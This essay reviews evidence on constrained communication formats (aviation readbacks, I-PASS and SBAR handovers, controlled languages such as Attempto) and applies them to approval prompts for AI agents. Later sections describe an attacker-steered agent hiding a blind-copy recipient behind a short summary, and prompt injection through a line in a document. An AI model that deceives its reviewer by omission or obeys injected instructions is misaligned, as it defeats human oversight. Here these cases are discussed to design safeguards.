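Long messages lead to more errors. In Cardosi's 1993 study, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4 per cent of the total but accounted for 26 per cent of the readback errors. Prinzo and colleagues measured length, as the number of topics in a message (such as altitude, heading or speed), separately from complexity. They scored complexity by giving one point to each digit and each anchor, so that "contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" scores six. Pilots read back 72 per cent of the simplest messages correctly and in full, but fewer than 15 per cent of those scoring seven or more. Most of this decline came from dropped words. Complexity had no statistically significant effect on how often pilots read back wrong information, but the number of topics did. They recommend no more than three topics in a message.

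A simulation experiment supports the finding on length. Cardosi reports that Daniel Morrow compared long and short messages and found that pilots made more readback errors and asked for more clarification after messages with four pieces of information. This is evidence for limiting how much a message contains, which is one part of a constrained format, but the experiment did not test the prescribed words.

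Evidence on the words themselves comes mostly from cases in which people departed from the standard and something went wrong, as at Tenerife and Sofia. Dassonville also recounts the 1997 crash of Garuda Indonesia flight 152 near Medan. The controller first gave a turn instruction under another aircraft's call sign. When he repeated it, he left out that the crew should approach the runway from the right. Several minutes of confusion about left and right turns followed before the aircraft hit the ground. A fixed form for the repeated instruction might have preserved the missing detail. But such cases can't show how much the standard reduces risk, because investigators study the flights that crash and not the many that land safely despite equally loose speech.

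Some widely quoted numbers have the same limitation. Deng and colleagues write in their abstract that readback anomalies contribute to about 80 per cent of aviation incidents. The NASA survey they cite for this figure covers all kinds of miscommunication, including cases where it was only a circumstance of the event, not a cause.

In a rough comparison based on the recordings, shortened readbacks contained errors more often than complete ones. By Prinzo and colleagues' counts, 118 of the 2,677 readbacks that left something out (4.4 per cent) also contained wrong information, compared with 33 of the 1,122 that left nothing out (2.9 per cent). Cardosi's 1993 figures show the same pattern, with errors in fewer than 1 per cent of full readbacks and 2 per cent of partial ones. Standard form and accuracy therefore go together, but one need not cause the other, because a long message or a busy cockpit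 could make a pilot both drop words and confuse numbers.

Changes over time also do not show whether full readbacks reduce errors. In approach control, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found in an earlier study that full readbacks had risen from 60 per cent of replies in the 1996 analysis to more than 82 per cent in 2004. This shows that pilots can become more thorough, but not that they made errors less often as a result. In en route control, full readbacks and errors were both about as common in 2017 as in 1993.

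Dassonville's survey of 38 controllers, part of a student design project, barely covers their views on non-standard wording. The controllers estimated on average that 9.5 per cent of transmissions involved at least moderate miscommunication. This is far above the error rates on the tapes, partly because the definition included every case in which the controller was unsure whether the pilot had understood. Dassonville sorted the controllers' explanations into groups such as incomplete readbacks, mistaken call signs, accents and fast speech, but had no group for non-standard phraseology.

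None of these tape studies and accident investigations compares standard and free wording under controlled conditions. A simulator experiment could do so by randomly assigning crews to one or the other, giving them all the same instructions, and planting the same errors for controllers to catch. It would also have to keep the amount of information equal, or a benefit of shorter messages could be mistaken for a benefit of prescribed words.

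### Text messages and automatic checks

Aviation is moving some clearances from speech to text. With Controller Pilot Datalink Communications, a controller can send a new frequency or altitude to one aircraft's screen, and in some cockpits the pilot can load it into the aircraft's systems with a button or two. Lennertz and colleagues describe such messages as immune to readback and hearback errors, since nobody has to repeat them aloud. The controller can still send the wrong clearance or choose the wrong aircraft, and the pilot can still misread the screen. Crews also lose the chance to overhear one another. At Tenerife, KLM's flight engineer became suspicious after overhearing a message between the tower and Pan Am.

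For clearances that remain spoken, software can check the readback alongside the controller. Early systems compared the instruction and readback using handwritten rules and templates, which Deng and colleagues say coped poorly with the variety of real radio speech. Strict phraseology would presumably make this kind of checking much easier. Deng and colleagues' system, SCOPE, uses a language model to handle the variety. A small classifier first judges whether an exchange belongs to a known type of readback. The system then retrieves similar instructions with a range of correct and incorrect readbacks as examples. The language model uses these to work out the intent and critical values of both messages, compares them, and produces a verdict, an explanation and a suggested correction.

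In tests on partly artificial exchanges, SCOPE classified 91.05 per cent correctly and corrected 96.63 per cent of the anomalous readbacks. A system this accurate could still raise mostly false alarms. If 9 per cent of correct readbacks set off an alarm, the ten hours of Kansas City recordings would have produced about 100 false alarms and at most nine real ones. An earlier European project, HAAWAII, met the same trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms when it tested readback checking on Icelandic traffic. Controllers in Dassonville's survey were wary even of live transcripts, which many expected to distract them.

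Other researchers are testing software in the controller's role. Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic training course of NATS, the British air traffic control provider, to test two programs, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for good flight paths, so neither is a language model. Both send instructions to simulated aircraft through a software interface with a defined set of actions. Instructors watch three half-hour exercises and grade the results. Human trainees must also demonstrate correct phraseology, but Carvell and colleagues left out this requirement because the interface handles communication. A good grade would therefore show that a program chose sound instructions but not that a pilot would have understood them over the radio.

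## Structured patient handovers in hospitals

In a handover, one clinician transfers a patient's care to another, usually at the end of a shift. A doctor starting the night may take charge of many patients they have never met and has to rely on what a tired colleague remembers to mention. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an average patient goes through 15 handovers over a five-day stay. Researchers have measured what happens to patients after hospitals adopt a fixed format for handovers. Unlike the studies of aviation radio, a few of these studies assigned the format at random.

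### The five fields of I-PASS

*Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a handover format whose name is a mnemonic for its five fields. The first field, illness severity, is stable, "watcher" (a patient who may get worse) or unstable. The patient summary covers the events that led to admission and the treatment so far. The action list gives each task an owner and a time. Situation awareness and contingency planning covers what might happen and what to do about it. In the last field, synthesis by the receiver, the incoming doctor summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

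Suppose a day doctor is handing over a child with asthma. In free form, the doctor might say: "Maya in bed 12 is six, asthma, came in this morning. She's much better, and we've stretched the salbutamol to every three hours. There's a potassium to come back. Her mum's staying the night." (Salbutamol opens the airways and can lower the level of potassium in the blood.) In I-PASS, the same handover might look like this:

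| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher |
| Patient summary | Six-year-old who came in this morning with a severe asthma attack. Improving on steroids and salbutamol. At 5 p.m. we went from a dose every two hours to one every three. |
| Action list | Night doctor: look up the potassium result at 9 p.m. and examine her before the 11 p.m. dose. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Three hours may be too long. If she needs a dose early, go back to every two hours and call the senior doctor. |
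| Synthesis by receiver | "Asthma, improving, but a watcher. Potassium at nine, examine her before the eleven o'clock dose. If she needs it early, back to two-hourly and I call the senior. What do I do if the potassium's low?" |

The day doctor knew all of this in both versions. The free-form handover is accurate, but it leaves out the day doctor's remaining worry, who should look up the result, and what to do if Maya gets worse. The night doctor's question shows that the structured version has a gap too.

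Only the first field of I-PASS restricts the doctor to set values. The others hold free text under a heading, so I-PASS is much looser than an approval card with typed fields. The synthesis resembles radio readback, except that the receiver uses their own words and can ask questions.

### Nine hospitals, before and after

The best-known test of I-PASS is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers measured errors at each hospital for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013. The two measurement periods covered 10,740 admissions.

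To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed patients' records, incident reports and daily reports from the residents (doctors in specialist training). Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. A medical error was any preventable failure in care, and a preventable adverse event was an error that harmed the patient.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
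|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable adverse events by 30 per cent. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly.

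The study had no comparison group of hospitals that didn't adopt the programme, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall. Starmer and colleagues still think it was the most likely cause. Handovers became more complete at the same time, and the rate of unpreventable harm, which better communication shouldn't affect, stayed about the same. But the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were working in, and may have searched less thoroughly in the second.

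The results also varied between hospitals. Handovers improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six and rose slightly at two. Two others began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, about double the rate at any of the remaining seven, and both improved greatly. Without them, the overall fall in errors would have been about 13 per cent.

### The format and the training

Besides the mnemonic, the programme included a two-hour workshop that taught general teamwork skills, an hour of role play, a computer module, training for senior doctors, forms that senior doctors used to observe handovers and give feedback, and a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. Feedback from a senior doctor might improve handovers in any format, and teamwork training might prevent errors that have nothing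 to do with handovers. The format and the training might also work only in combination, in which case it would make no sense to credit each with a share of the effect.

A trial could separate the effects of the format from those of the training by giving some doctors the format, some the training, some both and some neither. The closest trials cover only parts of this design.

Lee, Levine and Schultz (1996), in *Utility of a standardized sign-out card for new medical interns*, came closest to testing a format alone. They randomly assigned interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, to hand over with or without a card that prompted them for information. The next morning, the intern who had been on call reported any poor handover. Such reports appeared on 5.8 per cent of questionnaires in the group with the card and 14.9 per cent in the group without it. This favours the card,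 but only 25 nights across both groups had a reported poor handover, and the interns presumably knew whether their colleagues had used the card. A colleague's opinion that a handover was poor is also weak evidence of harm to a patient.

A trial in Aachen, Germany, shows what can happen when a hospital supplies a format without teaching it. *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters* (Verholen, Vogt and colleagues, 2021) describes how seven intensive care wards had a handover checklist on a tablet in some months and a dummy checklist, with items such as insurance status, in others. The doctors learned how to use the tablet but had no training in the checklist. Organ function after 48 hours, deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two checklists. However, the doctors used the real checklist in only 25.4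 per cent of handovers, so the trial provides little evidence about its effect when people use it.

Supervision can keep a format in use. In *Faculty Member Review and Feedback Using a Sign-Out Checklist* (Bump, Bost and colleagues, 2012), senior doctors used a checklist to review some interns' written handovers with them twice a month. These interns' handovers improved, while those of interns who received only the standard instruction got worse, and by the end the two groups differed by 23 per cent in content. This trial also combined a checklist with supervision, so it can't show whether the meetings would have worked as well without the checklist.

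### Later studies of I-PASS and SBAR

Later results for I-PASS are weaker than those of the 2014 study. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies of I-PASS and concluded with moderate certainty that it reduces errors and harm. Nearly all the supporting evidence came from the format's developers. Only two of the studies were randomised, and neither found a significant benefit for patients.

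One of those two trials introduced a Spanish version of the programme in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handovers became more complete, but there were 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme. The margin of error ran from a 26 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise, which just excludes the 30 per cent fall in the 2014 study. Intensive care may differ from ordinary wards, but the trial shows that fuller handovers don't always measurably reduce harm.

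McCarthy and colleagues partly defend I-PASS on the grounds that many later studies measured outcomes such as readmissions, which depend on much besides handovers, and that some may have left out parts of the training. They also raised their rating from low to moderate, partly because similar measures had worked in other fields, such as air travel. That argument is weak if they mean standard phraseology, because its effect is just as hard to isolate.

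Reported handover-related adverse events did fall in a larger programme, by 47 per cent at 32 hospitals that introduced I-PASS, according to *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022), a notice from the nursing leadership organisation AONL. The study involved 735 residents and 760 "faculty champions", roughly one for each resident. Few organisations could give a new format that much support, and the result doesn't show how well the format would work without it.

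Allen-Dicker and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of efforts to improve handovers between hospital doctors. All but one used a shared template. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. None of the four studies that measured deaths found a significant reduction, but all were too small to detect a modest one. Programmes that combined a template with both teaching and changes to working routines succeeded more often. But Starmer's team ran both of the combined programmes that reduced adverse events, in the 2014 study and its single-hospital predecessor, so this pattern may reflect that team's skill or methods as much as the combination.

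SBAR is a simpler format with four parts: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It began in the US Navy, and nurses often use it when they phone a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Maya's nurse might say that Maya is breathless an hour before her next dose (situation), that she came in with a severe attack and moved to three-hourly doses at five o'clock (background), that the gap between doses is probably too long (assessment), and that the doctor should come now and approve an early dose (recommendation). An SBAR call is more like an AI agent's request than a shift handover is, because the caller wants a decision.

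McCarthy and colleagues judge the evidence for SBAR to be of low certainty. They draw on a review by Müller and colleagues, in which five of 11 studies found significantly better patient outcomes, and most studies only compared results before and after SBAR was introduced. A second review, by Lo and colleagues, examined whether staff who learn SBAR go on to use it. Large improvements occurred only in classrooms, while those on working wards were small to moderate. Ten of its studies measured patient outcomes, but none also checked whether staff had followed the format, so a finding of no benefit could mean that the format failed or that staff did not use it.

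### What the fields change

Studies most consistently find that handovers contain more of the required information once a format is in place. In the nine-hospital study, Starmer and colleagues checked nine items in written handovers and five in spoken ones, and all 14 became significantly more common. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine items were still more common after 18 months. Rates of readmission and of several complications did not change significantly.

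Forgetting explains much of what goes missing from free-form handovers. In *The design and application of an intensive care unit point-of-care nursing handover checklist*, nurses easily forgot to mention possible complications and how to prevent them until an SBAR checklist required them to fill in sections on assessment and recommendations. Incidents fell from three in 60 handovers to one in 60, too few incidents to rule out chance. A fixed field reminds a well-meaning sender to include information that the receiver needs but the sender takes for granted.

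A field can also show whether a doctor had nothing to report or forgot the item. In an unstructured spoken handover, a doctor who doesn't mention the night ahead may expect no problems or may not have thought about it. When Starmer and colleagues scored handovers, they accepted "nothing to do" as a complete to-do list and an explicit statement that no problems were likely as a complete contingency plan.

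People may neglect whatever the format or the training doesn't emphasise. *A Randomized Cohort Controlled Trial to Compare Intern Sign-Out Training Interventions* (Lee, Terndrup and colleagues, 2017) compared four groups of interns, each given a different hour of training. One heard a lecture, one practised I-PASS, one was told to discuss and confirm tasks, and one designed its own protocol, which concentrated on contingency plans. The I-PASS group improved most in passing on patient information. The groups that concentrated on tasks or contingency plans improved most in those areas but fell behind the lecture group on basic patient information. Only one group tried each method, so some of these differences may have come from the groups themselves.

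A completed field can still be wrong. A day doctor who has misjudged Maya's condition will enter "stable", and the night doctor will see a complete form. The night doctor can at least examine her, and both doctors want her to get better. These studies didn't test senders who wanted to hide something, so they show that fixed fields reduce forgetting but not that they prevent deception.

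## Controlled natural languages for technicians and for machines

A controlled natural language restricts the sentences a writer can use, whereas I-PASS only prescribes headings for a doctor's sentences. The writer can still describe new situations but has fewer ways to be misunderstood. Aircraft manufacturers use one to write for mechanics, many of whom read English as a second language. Computer scientists have designed others that a program can translate into logic. Both uses are relevant to AI agents, because a person has to understand an agent's request, and a program could check the request before the person reads it.

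### Four scales for comparing languages

Kuhn found 100 controlled languages based on English alone, the oldest dating from 1930. All of them restrict English but leave it largely understandable. They otherwise differ widely, so he rates each from 1 to 5 on four scales. Each scale runs between ordinary English and propositional logic, a formal language that can only join whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not".

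The first scale, precision, rates how much of the meaning a reader can get from the words alone. At level 1 nearly every sentence is vague or ambiguous, and at level 5 every text has exactly one meaning, which a program can work out. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can express. Kuhn measures it by a few logical features, including statements about "every" member of a group, relations between two things, if-then rules and negation. Naturalness is how closely the language reads like ordinary English. Simplicity depends on how short an exact and complete description of the language could be. A language that needs only one page gets a 5, and English gets a 1 because nobody can write such a description.

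| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| American air traffic phraseology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Air traffic phraseology consists of more than 300 fixed patterns. It gets the lowest rating for expressiveness because it has no general way to refer to every member of a group. A controller rarely needs one, but an agent might need one to make a request. "Delete every log file that no running program is using" contains "every", a negation and a relation between files and programs. A fixed set of phrases could cover that request only if its designers had foreseen it.

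More precise languages tend to be less expressive. Across Kuhn's 100 languages, the rank correlation between precision and expressiveness is −0.66, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. A likely reason is that a designer who wants each sentence to have one meaning must decide what every construction means, both alone and in combination with others. Plurals, pronouns and "every" next to "not" all require such decisions, and the easiest way to avoid one is to leave the construction out.

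The correlation describes the languages people have built, so exceptions are possible. Formalized English, a language for recording knowledge, reaches 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness, but it sacrifices naturalness, with phrases such as "[bird with chrc a good health]". Air traffic phraseology gives up expressiveness but gains little precision, because controllers and pilots use ordinary English when no pattern fits, and the patterns themselves still depend on context.

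### Simplified Technical English

The aerospace industry began work on Simplified Technical English in 1979 and published it in 1986. It consists of about 60 rules and a dictionary. Writers may use a dictionary word only as its listed part of speech and in its approved meaning. "Follow", for example, means "come after", so writers have to tell mechanics to "obey" an instruction. Writers may not put more than three nouns in a row, and a sentence can have at most 20 words in a procedure and 25 in a description. Manufacturers may add their own technical names and verbs.

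These rules matter most for readers with limited English. According to *The case of English for aviation maintenance*, about 80 per cent of maintenance technicians worldwide are not native English speakers.

Suppose a manual contains the instruction "Replace fuel tank access panel seal after inspection." A mechanic could take "replace" to mean putting the old seal back or fitting a new one. The inspection could be of the seal or of the tank. The instruction also has five nouns in a row, which leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. A writer following the rules might put:

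1. Examine the inside of the fuel tank.
2. Install a new seal on the access panel.

The writer has to work out what the original meant to produce this version. This is probably the most useful effect of the rules, because the ambiguity is resolved by a writer who can ask an engineer instead of by a mechanic in a hangar. But if the writer guesses wrong, the instruction will be incorrect and just as clear.

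A company also needs a way to make its writers follow the rules. The machinery maker Caterpillar introduced its own controlled English in 1971, to avoid translating more than 20,000 publications for mechanics who spoke over 50 languages. It had 800 to 1,000 words with one meaning each, so "right" meant only the opposite of "left". Mechanics learned it in a course of 30 lessons. Caterpillar dropped it in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the guidelines in its documents. Some of the guidelines, such as avoiding "long and complicated sentences", left a lot to each writer's judgement.

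In 1990, Ford began using a stricter language in its assembly plants. Every sentence is a command that begins with a verb, as in "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING", and a program checks that it follows the rules. Ford's software can then list the parts a job needs and calculate how long it should take. Kuhn gives the language 3 for precision and only 1 for expressiveness. An agent's request is more like these commands than like a maintenance manual, since it usually consists of an action and the things affected. Ford's checker can reject a badly formed command, but it can't detect from the grammar alone that the grease belongs on a different part.

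### Tests with mechanics

For years the industry had little evidence that Simplified English, as people then called it, helped anyone. Several researchers tested it in the mid-1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996) fully describes the largest study. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996) also published that study as *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*. A work card is a set of written instructions for one maintenance job.

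The researchers used four real Boeing work cards, two easy and two difficult. Boeing had already rewritten all four in Simplified English, so neither version was written for the study. The researchers prepared each version in two page layouts, which made 16 cards. At eight sites across the United States, 175 licensed technicians each received one card and answered 19 or 20 questions about it with the card in front of them. Most of the questions came in pairs, one about a technical detail and one about where on the card to find it. The questions were the same for both versions and used neutral words where the versions differed. For example, if one version used "tag" and the other "identifier", the question used "marker".

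| Readers | Errors with ordinary English | Errors with Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers (157) | 17% | 15% |
| Non-native speakers (18) | 31% | 13% |
| Everyone (175) | 18% | 14% |

Non-native speakers gained by far the most from Simplified English, and did about as well with it as native speakers. But only nine of them read each version, and those nine were spread over eight cards, so one weak reader with a hard card could have shifted the result noticeably.

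Simplified English cut errors on the difficult cards from just under a fifth to 11 per cent, but made no significant difference on the easy cards. The original easy cards were already fairly simple, with an average of 8 to 13 words per sentence and few passive verbs. The original difficult cards averaged 17 to 19 words per sentence, and a quarter or more of their verbs were passive.

Chervak, Drury and Ouellette report that Simplified English significantly improved comprehension, but the significance depends on the analysis. When the researchers took the card and the layout into account, the overall effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.073, against the usual limit of 0.05). A separate analysis by native language found a highly significant effect, with accuracy rising from 76 to 86 per cent. Those figures match a simple average of the two language groups, which gives the 18 non-native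 speakers the same weight as the 157 native speakers. When everyone is weighted equally, the rise in accuracy is only about four points. The improvement for difficult cards is better supported, because it was significant in the main analysis and did not depend on the non-native speakers.

The technicians did not seem to notice the difference. They rated their cards on 15 scales, including the simplicity of the English, and the Simplified English version did not score significantly higher or lower overall on any of them. Someone choosing a format for approval prompts therefore shouldn't rely on asking users which they find clearer.

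Results from other studies are more mixed. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five experiments on Simplified English from the 1990s. The work-card study and an earlier study by Shubert and colleagues, which tested students on two procedures, found a significant benefit overall. In both, the benefit depended on the difficulty of the text, and in the earlier study non-native speakers gained the most. The other three experiments found no significant benefit, and none of the five found a significant saving in time.

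Two of the three negative studies tested only non-native speakers, the group that should have gained most. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) found a higher average score with Simplified English among maintenance students, but the difference could have been chance. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) found much the same result and suggested that weaker readers benefited more than stronger ones. Since the average was higher with Simplified English in both studies, a modest benefit that they were too small to confirm seems more likely than no benefit. The large gain among the 18 non-native technicians was probably partly due to chance.

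The easy cards are the closer comparison for approval prompts, because most prompts are short. If the results carry over, a controlled language would help most with long requests, such as plans with many steps, and with reviewers who read the language poorly. The work-card study measured only whether technicians understood the card. Reviewers of an agent's actions also have to object to wrong ones, and the study included no planted wrong instructions to test whether clearer English made people more likely to object.

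Shortening a message can slow people's response to it. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Carol Simpson at NASA, in which pilots heard cockpit warnings from a speech synthesiser. They responded about a second faster to full sentences such as "The fuel pressure is low" than to pairs of keywords such as "fuel low", even though the sentences took longer to play. The pilots said the extra words gave them time to understand the important ones. The effect may be weaker on a screen, where readers can look again, but the shortest prompt still may not be the one they respond to fastest.

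Mechanics can also ask for help when they don't understand an instruction, a safeguard that no writing rule provides. A study described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) found that language errors in maintenance typically came to light before anyone had made a mistake on the aircraft, usually because the mechanic asked for help or looked perplexed. An approval prompt that offers only "approve" and "refuse" gives the reviewer no way to ask, and no colleague is there to notice that the reviewer looks confused. Asking also works only when readers realise that they haven't understood, so it doesn't help a mechanic who confidently misinterprets "replace".

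### How Attempto gives a sentence one reading

Simplified Technical English reduces ambiguity but leaves too much for a program to interpret sentences reliably. Attempto Controlled English, first presented in 1996 as a language for software specifications, can be translated by a program, sentence by sentence, into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about "every" and "some". Its vocabulary has about 100,000 words, and users can add their own. Its precision comes from its grammar and from rules that assign one reading wherever English allows several.

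Gao (2019), in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning*, gives the example "A customer enters a card with a code." In English, the customer may be using a code to enter the card, or the card may have a code on it. Attempto has a rule that a phrase beginning with a preposition, such as "with a code", always belongs to the verb. The sentence therefore has only the first reading. In a simplified notation, where *e* stands for the act of entering, the translation is:

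There are a customer *x*, a card *y*, a code *z* and an act *e* such that enter(*e*, *x*, *y*) and with(*e*, *z*).

A writer who means the other reading has to put "A customer enters a card that has a code." A second rule attaches a clause beginning with "that" to the noun just before it, so the code now belongs to the card:

There are a customer *x*, a card *y*, a code *z* and an act *e* such that enter(*e*, *x*, *y*) and has(*y*, *z*).

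The program that translates the sentence into logic also paraphrases it in English, so writers can check which meaning they have chosen without reading the logic. If the paraphrase isn't what they meant, they reword the sentence and try again. This works like a readback on aviation radio, with the advantage that a paraphrase shows how the program interpreted the sentence, which an exact repetition would not.

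Gao also describes drawbacks. Casual users find the grammar hard to learn and may need many attempts to write a sentence the program accepts. The results are often stilted, and some rules go against a reader's instinct. After "Brad is an actor. He is handsome," an English speaker takes "he" to be Brad, but Attempto links "he" to the nearest suitable noun, "actor". Kuhn notes that even in logical form, sentences with plurals or words such as "can" and "must" often need extra background rules before a program can draw sensible conclusions from them.

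Software can take over much of the writing. Processable English, a related language, has an editor that shows which kinds of word may come next, so writers don't have to memorise the grammar. An AI agent could presumably write requests in such a language, and the translation program would reject any sentence outside the grammar. Reading those requests would be a separate problem for the reviewer.

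Suppose an agent asks for permission with the sentence "The agent deletes a folder with a script." Under Attempto's rule, this means that the agent uses a script to delete the folder, but a reviewer who doesn't know the rule may think that the script is inside the folder. The reviewer may also be more confident in that misreading because the system advertises its language as unambiguous. The remedy is to show the reviewer only sentences that people read in the same way as the program, such as "The agent uses a script to delete a folder." A paraphrase can do this if the software that writes it avoids all constructions that people find ambiguous, including those its own rules can resolve.

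### Conversations in Controlled English

A precise sentence can also be too long to read. Preece, Gwilliams and colleagues (2014), in *Conversational Sensing*, developed a way for people and machines to exchange information in police work, border security and emergencies. The machines use a controlled language called ITA Controlled English among themselves. People may use it too, but can write ordinary English if they prefer. Four kinds of exchange connect the two:

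- In a confirm exchange, a person writes in ordinary English, the system translates the message into Controlled English, and the person accepts or corrects the result.
- In an ask/tell exchange, one participant sends a query or a statement in Controlled English and another answers it or asks for more.
- In a gist/expand exchange, the system shows a person a short, informal version of a longer message, and the person can request the full text.
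- In a why exchange, a person or a machine asks for the reasons behind a statement and receives an answer that begins with "because".

In one of the worked examples, a patrol reports a suspicious black saloon heading south with the licence plate DEF456. The system's version begins "there is a vehicle named v48 that has DEF456 as registration" and then gives the colour, body type and direction of travel. The system has replaced "license plate" with "registration", the term in its model of the world, and dropped "suspicious" because the model has no such concept. The patrol may have reported the car only because it looked suspicious, so the translation, though precise, may omit the reason for the message. The patrol can notice this at the confirm step, but a missing word is easy to overlook in a text that is otherwise correct.

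The system then compares the registration with its records and infers a possible sighting of a suspect called John Smith. If a security analyst asks why, the system explains that its records link John Smith to the registration DEF456 and that the vehicle has that registration. The analyst can see from this that nobody has recognised the driver, and could ask for a photograph before sending anyone after the car.

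An agent that asked for approval in this way might show the finance manager the gist "Send the quarterly report to the auditor" and list every recipient in the expanded version. The manager could find the blind copy by expanding the gist, but would have no particular reason to do so. A gist is safe only if it includes whatever would make the reader want the full version. An agent steered by an attacker can't be trusted to choose those facts, and a program that chose them would need a rule such as "always show recipients outside the company".

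The "why" exchange has a similar limit. The system in the example reached its conclusion by applying rules to recorded facts, so it can explain that conclusion. An AI agent that answers the same question in its own words produces another free-text description, which may not match what led it to act.

Preece and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in which a prototype gathered usable Controlled English from untrained people. The result supports the first half of the process, from people to machines. An approval prompt goes from machine to person, so a test of it would need to measure how often people expand a gist and whether they do so at the right times.

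### Freestone's case against natural language for command

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) argues that natural language is a poor medium for commanding machines. He reasons that human language evolved among people whose interests partly agreed and partly conflicted, so it suits deception and deliberate vagueness as well as honest cooperation. Speakers also leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. This saves effort in conversation, but it can make a command fail if the receiver fills in something different.

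According to Freestone, programming languages avoid this because each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. An AI agent brings the problem back because it turns an order in ordinary language into code, a request to another program or a series of clicks, and the commander's intent can be lost in the process. If a user asks for a flight "next Wednesday" at around seven, the agent has to decide which Wednesday, whether seven means morning or evening, and how close to seven is close enough.

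Armies have long dealt with the same weakness in orders between people by using phonetic alphabets, readbacks and standard order formats, such as one with headings for situation, mission, execution, administration and command. These methods still rely on shared training for everything the order leaves out. For instance, a soldier knows without being told that a commander wants to avoid casualties. Soldiers can also be punished or lose face for misleading someone, whereas an agent cannot. Freestone therefore recommends that the army keep agents to low-stakes work, have a person sign off any output that leads to outside action, and use structured prompts where practical.

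He also recommends back briefing, in which the agent restates its understanding of the order in its own words before acting. This is the closest of his proposals to an approval prompt. He acknowledges that it takes time and can't ensure that the agent then does what it has described. Structured prompts also have drawbacks, since they take away the ease of plain language, which is much of the reason for using a language model, and attackers can still get round the model's safeguards.

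The argument conflates two problems that need different solutions. Ambiguity explains why an agent might book the wrong flight, but it doesn't explain prompt injection, which Freestone also attributes to natural language. "Send this file to the following address" is clear, and it does harm because the model treats a line in a document as an instruction. Precise formal languages such as SQL have had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A stricter grammar for agents would not by itself create that separation.

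Freestone also understates how much programming languages depend on context. For instance, which files `make clean && make` deletes depends on a project file not named in the command.

A further objection is that missing context does harm only if the receiver can't supply it. Freestone grants that an agent can ask clarifying questions and that training on military documents would help it understand orders. His view that agents are far from reliable enough for general use is also already outdated, since they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. An agent that understands people better will misread fewer orders, but it won't necessarily be harder to deceive, and its reports won't necessarily be easier to check. The objection therefore weakens the case against ordinary language more than the case for requiring a person's approval on high-stakes actions.

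### One meaning, but false or incomplete

Kuhn's precision scale doesn't measure how words connect to things in the world, because every language has that problem. A sentence can therefore get the highest precision rating and still be false. Suppose the finance manager's agent writes, "The agent sends the file Q3-report.xlsx to keller@harrowaudit.example." A program can catch a wrong file name by comparing the sentence with the tool call.

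The missing blind copy is harder to catch, because the sentence is true whether or not a stranger also gets the report. In logic it means only that there is an act of sending in which the file goes to Keller. Nothing in it rules out a second recipient. To rule one out, the agent would have to add "Every recipient of the email is keller@harrowaudit.example", which in logic is:

For every *x*, if *x* is a recipient of the email, then *x* = keller@harrowaudit.example.

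This sentence is false when there is a blind copy, so a program can catch the error. The format would have to require such a sentence in every request, and the language would have to be expressive enough to include the word "every". By Kuhn's rating, air traffic phraseology is not expressive enough for this.

The manager would probably have understood the first sentence to mean that only Keller gets the report. Gao explains that people constantly draw conclusions from unstated assumptions. If they are told that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety flies, and they withdraw that conclusion if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary first-order logic doesn't allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. A manager who reads a short, precise request will therefore often infer more than it strictly means, and an agent can mislead the manager without writing anything false.

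Gao proposes adding default assumptions to controlled languages so that programs can draw the same conclusions as people. A designer could use this idea to make leaving something out count as a statement, with a rule that an email has no recipients except those named in the request. The agent's first sentence would then imply that there was no blind copy, and the program could reject it as false.

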